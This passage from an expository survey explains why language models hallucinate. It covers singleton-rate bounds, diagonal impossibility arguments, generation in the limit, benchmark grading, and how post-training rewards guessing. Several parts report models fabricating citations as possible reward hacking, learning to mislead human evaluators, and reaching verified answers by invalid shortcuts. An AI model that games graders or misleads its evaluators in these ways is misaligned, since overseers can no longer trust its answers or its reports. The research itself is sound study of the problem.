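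The 2025 paper rederived this result from the Is-It-Valid bound and extended it to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. In this version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data are N question-and-answer pairs, some of which may have "I don't know" as the answer. A singleton is a question that appears exactly once with a real answer, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Theorem 2 states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

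err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 appears because each question now has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with √N allows for an unlucky sample.

The central step of the proof is to imagine drawing the answer to an unseen question after training ends, which is possible because that answer had no influence on training. The classifier has already labeled the possible answers by then, so whatever labels it gave them, its expected score on that question is no better than a coin toss.

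### The birthday calculation

In their introduction, Kalai and colleagues give a summary that is easy to remember. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they write, base models should hallucinate on "at least 20% of birthday facts". Theorem 2 guarantees somewhat less. With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, 2/|E| takes away 0.55 percentage points, and the sampling term takes away an amount that depends on N:

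| Training items (N) | Subtracted for sampling | Guaranteed error, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 4.2 points | 15.3% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The guarantee never reaches 20%, and δ lowers it further. N is the number of birthday statements, not tokens, so a million is already large. The figures for small N are low because the proof is conservative, not because models trained on fewer statements would do better.

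The theorem also shows that a calibrated model's error rate can be very close to 20%. Kalai and colleagues describe a training method that memorises every answer in the data and picks a date at random for anyone else, abstaining as often as abstentions occur in the text. The resulting model is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million items its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so "about 20%" summarises the result better than "at least 20%".

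The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 80 of 100 birthday statements are about Einstein and the other 20 are each about a different person, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The error rate likewise covers questions that come up in the same proportions as in the text, so most of them are about Einstein. The errors fall on people the training data never mention. They do not have to fall on the 20 people mentioned once, because a model can memorise those birthdays. The singletons only indicate how many unmentioned people there are.

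### Tests of the theory

Real models break several of the theorem's assumptions, so the singleton rate may not matter much in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton or "monofact" rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so the result is compatible with a bound that starts from the monofact rate and subtracts miscalibration.

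Miao and Kearns then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. They fine-tuned T5-small, an early and very small transformer, on 10,000 invented biographies, about 28% of which were monofacts, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. They think the repetition makes a model overconfident about facts it has learned well, so it produces uncertain ones less often.

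This result supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and error, but it does not provide a reliable way to reduce hallucination. When Miao and Kearns repeated examples late in the training of two GPT-2 models, hallucination increased, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8 to 10%. Ordinary training without repetition kept improving accuracy, so repetition lowered hallucination but sacrificed some accuracy. A model might also simply write about the repeated people more often. The size of the effect varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns used the bound as a qualitative guide, not a formula for predicting error rates.

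The theory also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which should be tested. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used this assumption to prove that a model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. If a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, it almost certainly gives some to false ones. If it spreads that probability widely, most of it goes to false statements because they are so numerous. If it concentrates the probability on a few statements, it has no basis for choosing the true ones. Only models that never produce anything new avoid the problem. In this framework, though, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the corpus could have produced, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination.

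Treating all unseen statements as equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays, but it is wrong for much of science, where known results make some untested ideas far more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) that a model could make essentially no discoveries under the original assumptions. They added a "frontier" of unseen statements that each have a fair chance of being true. A model that draws on this frontier will produce both discoveries and errors, in a ratio that depends on how likely the statements are to be true. If each has a 50% chance, the model should make one discovery per error.

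Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b. In one task, a model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of a crystal's structure, and had to name the exact material. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. A monofact here was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. Both models identified more of the new materials when the training set contained more monofacts, and the same was true of a task in editing DNA sequences. The trend remained when the researchers held the number of different element combinations constant, so variety alone did not explain it.

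The experiment measured gpt-oss-20b's errors on materials it had not seen but that came from the same 2024 database. As monofacts increased, the model produced more correct new materials and also more wrong ones. Training on the data three or five times instead of once made calibration worse where monofacts were common, and the link between monofacts and correct new materials disappeared. These results come from fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets, and the scoring gives no credit for a suitable material that differs from the recorded one. But they suggest that a model's errors about unseen facts and its useful guesses about them have a common source, at least where the subject has some structure to learn, so suppressing everything uncertain would remove both.

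### Errors on facts that do have a pattern

Rare facts are only one reason for a base model to fail the Is-It-Valid test. A pattern may exist that the model cannot represent. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the previous two. Consider these openings:

- She lost it and was completely out of…
- He lost it and was completely out of…

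Suppose a sentence about a woman should end "out of her mind" and one about a man should end "out of his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases. If it writes "her" with probability q and "his" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q about the woman and q about the man. When the two openings are equally common, its average error rate is one half whatever q is. More training text cannot change this, but a model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem.

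DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" looks like a more recent case of the same problem, since the model receives tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter before it answers, and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data and infer that R1 is a better model for the task. Other questions are too hard for any model. For example, nobody can decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, so a calibrated model that attempts it will almost always be wrong.

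A base model can also make errors because a prompt is unlike its training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be such a prompt for some models. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which base models copy. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text in their proof, and they expect higher error rates when the text contains errors. They note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

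A model can also have the relevant facts and still give the wrong answer, which none of these causes quite explains. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk such short distances, but then the car stays at home. Hu and colleagues also wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models named the wrong scientist in between 2.5% and 37.2% of their answers. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked only about the decisive fact.

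Hu and colleagues argue that a frequent association in the training text can outweigh information in the prompt. Their supporting theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between two candidate outputs, which is most of what the theorem is meant to explain. The test results are better evidence, but they come from finished chatbots with web search turned off, so they do not show how much of the problem comes from pretraining.

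### How far the proof reaches

Kalai and colleagues prove their bounds for base models only. They point out that anyone could build a language model that never hallucinates from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can make a model both more accurate and less calibrated. The researchers attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training largely to the way tests are scored.

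Theorem 2 also assumes only one way to write each fact, as when a prompt asks for a birthday in a fixed format. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when several wordings are possible, but do not prove it. Nakkiran and colleagues found calibration across different wordings, which suggests that the assumption simplifies the proof but does not produce the result. The effect of people asking questions in different proportions from the training text is less clear. A chatbot will make fewer errors than the singleton rate implies if its users mostly ask about famous people, and more if they ask about their neighbours.

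In other respects the result is very general. The errors come from fitting the distribution of text, so a system with a completely different design from the transformer, which is behind today's language models, would make them too if it was trained towards the same goal and fitted the text equally well. Nor does the result depend on predicting one word at a time, since any distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. Critics sometimes blame hallucination on word-by-word prediction, because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" must then give a date, but people also speak one word at a time.

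### What this means for Lenat and Marcus

Lenat and Marcus were right that training for plausible output yields falsehoods, and the proof strengthens their case in one way. They attributed the falsehoods to flaws in the text, which contains misinformation and leaves out what everyone knows. Kalai and colleagues show that models would produce some falsehoods even if the training text had no errors. This also limits one remedy Lenat and Marcus proposed, using Cyc to filter falsehoods out of the training data. Filtering would reduce the errors that models copy, but models would still invent birthdays.

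Invented references, their best-known kind of example, fit the theory less well. Kalai and Vempala single out references as something pretraining gives a model no statistical reason to invent, even though they look like typical arbitrary facts. Even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' websites and in several indexes, so few references should occur only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because their parameters have limited capacity and must store a great deal besides titles. This would fit the large difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the share of fake medical references. If this explanation is right, larger models or a database lookup should help, and neither requires a system that reasons with symbols.

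The theory gives even less support to the claim that language models lack the reasoning they need. ChatGPT's mistake about Romeo was a failure to apply a rule, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. A particular model may still represent the rule badly, as the trigram model does with "her" and "his", but only tests of that model can show whether it does.

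A symbolic system could not supply an unrecorded birthday either, but Cyc would have the advantage of being able to report that no conclusion follows from what it has stored. A language model can learn to write "I don't know" in the same situation, but pretraining does little to teach this because people who write about a birthday usually know the date.

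## Whether false output can be eliminated in principle

Kalai and colleagues proved their error bound only for base models, so it leaves open whether a system built or trained differently could avoid false statements altogether. Several papers since 2024 argue that no system can. Nearly every one uses different formal definitions of "hallucination" and "inevitable".

### A truth that contradicts every model

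In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) avoid defining truth in the real world by assuming a truth function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any input, finishes and returns an output. A model hallucinates if, however many examples of f it has trained on, its output still differs from f's on at least one input.

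Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. An invented case with four models and four yes-or-no questions shows how it works:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No | Yes |
| Model B | Yes | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model C | No | Yes | **No** | Yes |
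| Model D | No | No | Yes | **No** |
| Truth function f | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row reverses each bold answer on the diagonal. Model A answers "yes" to question 1, so the true answer is "no". Model B answers "yes" to question 2, so the true answer is also "no", and so on. Each model is therefore wrong at least once. Adding a fifth model requires only a fifth question, whose true answer is the opposite of that model's answer.

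The method also works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every stage of its training. (The training examples come from f itself, but a model that has seen ten examples appears only after the first ten rows, when those ten answers are already settled.)

If an answer can be any string of text, the possible answers never run out, so f can make every model wrong infinitely often. The true answer to question n only has to differ from the answers of the first n models. Model A is then wrong on every question, Model B on every question from the second onwards, and so on. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, offer a version that needs only two possible answers, and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".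 In their proof, they mistakenly make the true answer to question k contradict model k mod (k + 1). That remainder is always k, so they contradict each model only once. Returning to each model again and again (A, then A and B, then A, B and C) repairs the proof.

The theorem shows that no question-answerer is right in every possible world, which doesn't imply that every question-answerer is wrong in the actual one. The proof takes the models as given and then defines f to contradict them. It doesn't show that the truth about medicine, geography, or anything else people ask about is such a function. If the truth about a subject is computable, then the program that computes it gets every answer right.

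Xu and colleagues also name real problems that particular kinds of model cannot solve. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n cannot finish the list once n is large enough. At n = 20 there are more than a million strings. An unfinished list counts as a hallucination here because the definition covers any output that differs from f's, but it is not a plausible falsehood. Taken literally, the definition even covers "I don't know", though the researchers later say that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

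Mohsin and colleagues add a better example, in which the truth is not invented to contradict a model. The halting problem asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" will be wrong infinitely often, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, someone could correct them with a table and obtain the perfect checker that Turing ruled out. The limit applies to questions programmers do ask, such as whether a loop will terminate, but only for a system that has to give a verdict.

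### Symbolic systems face the same limit

None of this depends on neural networks, next-word prediction or training on text. Cyc is a program, so it could have a row in the table, either alone or joined to a language model. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) notes that the system in such arguments may be "neural, symbolic, statistical, rule-based, or hybrid".

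Xu and colleagues appear to disagree, since they call their theorem inapplicable to models that draw on databases and symbolic reasoning, because such models receive information about f from somewhere other than training examples. This is true for a particular f, since anyone who knows f can write it into the database. But once the database and rules are fixed, the combined system is again a computable function, and the same construction produces a new f that contradicts it. Extra knowledge may well make a system more accurate about the real world, but the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect more from Cyc than from a language model.

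Imamura considers systems that may abstain. Such a system can avoid false answers by always abstaining, so the question is how much it can answer without error. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest undecided. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, whatever it does with the rest. A program that searches for a proof and a refutation at the same time would eventually settle every statement that has either, but on an undecided statement it would search forever and never abstain.

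A logical reasoner that always replies and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that its own axioms settle. This limit disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can settle every statement. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list this arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the time needed to settle a statement grows doubly exponentially with its length, which can make the program impractical to run.

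### Breadth against validity

A separate line of research concerns what a system can learn from true examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly picks a language K, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known list. K can be thought of as the set of all true statements. The adversary then reveals the strings of K one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and it is never told whether its outputs are right. The algorithm wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K.

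Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can win for every countable list, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that an algorithm usually cannot work out which language K is.

Number sequences, which they use to explain Gold's result, show how both can be true. Suppose each candidate is a set of evenly spaced integers that either starts somewhere and continues upwards forever or continues forever in both directions. If the algorithm has been given every integer from −5 to 100, K might be all the integers or only those from −5 up. If −6 then appears, K might still be all the integers or only those from −6 up. The algorithm doesn't need to settle which, because it can take any two numbers it has been given and keep adding their difference to the larger one, and every result will belong to K. This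 method never outputs anything below the smallest number the algorithm has been given.

Validity, in other words, came with a loss of breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that some such loss is unavoidable if breadth means covering everything. In its version of the problem, the examples are drawn at random from K. A generator is consistent if, with enough training data, it gives no probability to strings outside K. It has breadth if it eventually gives some probability to every unseen string in K. A model that always outputs "I am a language model" is consistent but has no breadth.

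For any list of candidate languages from which K cannot be identified, no next-token generator can produce everything in K and nothing outside it, even if it can call a code interpreter or another AI system. The idea behind the proof is that if the generator's possible outputs matched K exactly, one could identify K by comparing them with each candidate language, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible for such lists.

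Full breadth is a strict requirement, however, and Kleinberg and Wei (2025) relax it in *Density Measures for Language Generation*. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and measure what share of the first N strings the algorithm ever produces, as N grows. They found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least a fixed positive share of K. According to Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, later work raised the guaranteed share to one half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it gets no credit for strings the adversary reveals first.

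An average of one half can still hide large gaps. For some lists, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large "sparse holes" in K, according to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) looks at breadth locally because no single ranking captures all the ways in which texts are related. Such gaps would matter for a chatbot because its users choose the subject, and a system that covers half of all truths may have no answer to a question that falls into a hole.

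Still, a chatbot doesn't need to be able to produce every true sentence. Most questions need only one correct answer, and a system that has none can abstain. The impossibility also depends on learning only from valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and full breadth are both achievable for every countable list if the learner also sees strings marked as not belonging to K. Pretraining on true text supplies no such examples, but post-training does whenever a person or a program marks an answer as wrong. This supports Lenat and Marcus's complaint about learning from plausible text, but it suggests feedback on errors as the remedy rather than a symbolic reasoner.

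### Four properties that cannot all hold

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, is concerned with how a model combines what it already knows. He pictures the parts of a network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- **Truthful reporting:** the parts report what they know.
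- **Information conservation:** the answer expresses no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- **Participation:** every part with relevant knowledge contributes.
- **Optimality:** the answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no method of combining the parts can guarantee all four when the parts "contest" a fact, meaning that they all hold it and compete to assert it. The proof draws on Green and Laffont's theorem from the economics of auctions. Roughly, payments that make honest bidding worthwhile and lead to the best outcome do not, in general, add up to zero. The corresponding imbalance in the network is confidence that none of the parts supplied.

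His own example raises the question of whether a useful system needs all four. Someone asks how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but it has none about the outcome. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, claim to have no information at all, or express doubt even about the information it has. It could also answer that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last answer irritating and unsatisfying compared with a confident invention. But the answer is true, it uses all the relevant information the model has, and most people would probably call it the right one.

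Information conservation is also a strange requirement. Suppose a car was equally likely to be red or not red, and two independent witnesses, each right 80% of the time, both say it was red. The probability that it was red is then 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%, which is correctly higher than the 80% that either witness alone would justify. Karpowicz himself proves that any reasoning that brings out substantial new content must break strict conservation, and he calls strict conservation "the wrong lever for safety".

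He also states that the theorem does not prove any output false, since excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. In his analysis of the transformer, the size of the excess depends on how one divides the network into parts, although the output stays the same. The theorem concerns how confidence is accounted for inside a model. A designer can give up conservation, and some user satisfaction, and still avoid false statements.

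### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to the diagonal argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the argument and strengthen it by proving that a single set of correct answers can make every computable model wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute such a set, since that program would be an exception. But they point out that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but only about one user in a million asks one of them.

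Their theorem concerns the probability of a hallucination:

Pr[h(S) ∉ F(S)] < ε

Here S is a random question, h(S) is the model's answer, F(S) is the set of acceptable answers and ε is any target above zero. They prove that one training method can meet any such target, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, whatever the truth is and however the questions are distributed. This requires that every question has an acceptable answer, the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions, every training answer is acceptable, and there are enough training questions. Knowing in advance how many are enough also requires a limit on how often long questions occur.

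In this method, the program memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. Only finitely many questions are shorter than a given length, so with enough data the program will almost certainly have seen nearly everything that users are likely to ask. But with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and a length limit of 20 characters, the formula from Suzuki and colleagues requires more than 10³⁰ examples, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. They also show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language or the world.

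Suzuki and colleagues do not offer the theorem as a practical method, and it would be useless as one. It does show, as they intended, that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people actually encounter. If a chatbot is often wrong, the cause is its data or its algorithm, including limits on computing time. This is compatible with the error bound for base models, because that bound depends on facts missing from the training data, and Suzuki and colleagues assume enough data that hardly anything is missing. They also assume that the truth stays fixed, whereas people often ask chatbots about recent events.

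### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues offer a system built from a database and a calculator as a counterexample to the claim that false output is inevitable. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for ...", and does sums such as 3 + 8. It abstains from everything else. If the database is right and the calculator works, the system never states a falsehood.

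A calculator correctly answers sums that nobody has entered before. Xu and colleagues write that a model that answers any unseen question will hallucinate "in some formal world". For a calculator, that would be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. Where a subject follows known rules, a system can answer unlimited new questions without risking error in the real world.

The system could not summarise a letter, explain a diagnosis or find the fault in a program, and it would turn away most of what people ask chatbots. Someone would have to check each new entry in its database, and letting it draw its own conclusions about subjects without exact rules would allow errors back in. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but it does not show that a broadly useful one can avoid hallucinating. How many correct answers a system must withhold to avoid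 a given number of false ones depends on how well it can distinguish correct answers from false ones, and no theorem about all possible systems can settle that.

### Some input, some rate, or a rate that matters

An algorithm can keep making errors forever while its error rate tends to zero. For example, one that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes only 20 errors in the first million steps. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, an algorithm can stop making errors altogether on countable lists of languages. Panigrahi and colleagues show that on some uncountable lists it cannot stop, but it can bring its error rate down to zero. They also show that for any rate above zero, there is an uncountable list on which that rate is the lowest achievable. The results for uncountable lists are less relevant to practice, because the set of all languages that computer programs can recognise is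 countable.

The results differ in what they make unavoidable:

| Result | What is unavoidable | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | Errors on some inputs, possibly infinitely many | The truth may be any computable function |
| Halting problem (Mohsin and colleagues) | Errors on infinitely many inputs | The system must answer yes or no |
| Abstaining systems (Imamura) | Abstaining on some questions that have provable answers | The system always replies and is never wrong |
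| Full breadth (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Some invalid outputs or some missing valid ones | Learning from valid examples only, when K cannot be identified |
| Auction of ideas (Karpowicz) | Losing one of four properties | The parts contest a shared fact |
| Base-model bound (Kalai and colleagues) | A positive rate of false statements | A calibrated model and facts with no pattern |

Of these, only the base-model bound gives an error rate that could be estimated from real text, and it does not cover post-trained models. Whether a rate matters depends on the use. One error in a million answers is negligible in a pub quiz, but a service answering a billion medical questions at that rate would give a thousand wrong answers.

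Lenat and Marcus make the strong claim that no amount of training could make a language model reliable enough on its own. That claim requires a proof that the rate of false output must stay too high for serious use, which none of these theorems provides. The computability limits apply equally to Cyc, and the limit on learning from valid examples disappears once the training data also includes errors labeled as errors.

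## How later training rewards guessing, and how it can reward accuracy

The phrase "trained to be plausible" fits a base model well but a finished chatbot less well, because post-training adjusts the same parameters towards other goals. Preference training favours answers that people like, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours answers that pass an automatic check. Developers also choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores. These criteria are more closely related to correctness than a text's probability is, but they can still reward a confident falsehood.

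### When raters cannot check

Suppose a user asks for a legal precedent, and a rater in preference training has to choose between an answer that names a case and the answer "I don't know of one". A rater who looks up the case and finds it doesn't exist will choose the second. But a rater with two minutes and no legal database may well choose the first, which is more specific and looks better supported. After training on many such choices, the model will produce answers that look supported, whether or not they are.

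In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that the overall rate of invented references rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US case law, scientific papers and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct reference, so any reference given in reply to them was invented.

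He then changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models and reduced it in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result. A larger base model that he added later fabricated more when asked for citations, so the increase in post-trained models is a firmer finding than the decrease in base models.

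To see what a careless rater would reward, Naboulsi trained a preference model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The model scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

None of this proves that raters caused the fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase it most where it was most tempting, but it did not. A model that follows instructions better will also supply more references when asked. He concludes that the reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be to blame, and notes that proof would require changing the reward during training. He also cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators although nobody had trained them to.

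### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Tests have a similar effect when they use binary grading, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that answers "September 10" whenever it is asked for a birthday it doesn't know gets about one point per 365 questions. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

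They surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) and software repairs that must pass a set of tests (SWE-bench). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even under its rubric, "I don't know" may score below a "fair" reply that contains a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models for at least some of the grading, and these models occasionally give a bluff full marks.

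A separate test for hallucination does little to change this. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with a chatbot's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can measure that habit with one test and remove it without lowering scores on other tests, but abstaining lowers scores on nearly all of them.

How much this matters depends on how closely developers follow the scores. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for them whenever they choose data, designs and training methods. They give arguments for this claim about companies' internal decisions, but no measurements.

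### Two models on SimpleQA

Results for two of OpenAI's own models show how much an accuracy score can hide. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues give the first three columns of this table, and the last follows from them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
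| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

On accuracy, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by two percentage points. It answered 51 more questions in every hundred, and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L. The scores are equal at L = 2/49, so gpt-5-thinking-mini leads once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points.

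Both scores in the last column are negative, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would beat both models with a score of 0. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. The comparison with that program is a little unfair because the questions do not mention any penalty, and under binary grading, guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining. The pressure to score well on benchmarks also has limits, since OpenAI released the newer model even though its accuracy on this test was lower.

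### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the cost of an error into the question itself. Their sample instruction is to answer only when more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer is right with probability q, the expected score for giving it is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

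This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The text of the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 0.75 target, which the *Nature* version corrects.) A target of 0 carries no penalty, so it is the same as binary grading.

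Exams have long used such penalties, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would go further by stating the penalty in the prompt and applying it in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, instead of only in special tests for hallucination. If the penalty is not stated, a model that guesses more often does better when the penalty is light but worse when it is heavy. If it is stated, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. The right level depends on the use because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues give the example in the *Nature* version of an invented capacity limit for an elevator, which does more harm than an invented acronym.

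They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the penalty, the method beat plain answering for all four models at every penalty, including zero.

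The result at a penalty of zero partly reflects the experiment's design. The prompt at that penalty forbade abstaining, so the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers, which is a different method. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the double check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

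### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes a model's parameters directly, whereas a benchmark influences a model only through its developers. Each step starts with a question whose answer the developers know, or with a programming task that has tests. The model writes several responses, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer. A verifier gives 1 point to each response whose answer is right and 0 to the rest. The training program then raises the probability of the responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

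In the most widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the size of each adjustment depends on the response's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

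If 70% of the statements about Australia's capital in the pretraining corpus name Canberra, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. If later training uses a verifier that accepts only "Canberra", the average reward is the probability q that the model gives that answer, which is highest at q = 1. The proportions in the corpus still affect where this later training starts and whether the right answer appears among the sampled responses. But they no longer determine the target of training, so "trained to be plausible" doesn't describe all of it.

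This training still rewards accuracy only if the verifier is correct. If the answer key wrongly listed "Sydney", the model would learn to answer "Sydney". A verifier that checks only the final answer also cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky or improper one. Naboulsi describes work by Ren and colleagues (2026) in which models sometimes reached the correct answer to a science problem by an invalid shortcut, such as trying out candidates. The rate of such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 37.4% on the hardest.

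### The cost of rewarding only correctness

Training can also use binary grading, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a group of two responses, an abstention and a hallucination. Under this reward both score 0, so both have an advantage of zero and training favors neither. In the paper's experiments, a binary reward quickly drove abstention to almost nothing, while a three-way reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, kept it at a meaningful level.

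When OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, many people noticed that they hallucinated more than the earlier o1. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the table on his blog:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
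|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

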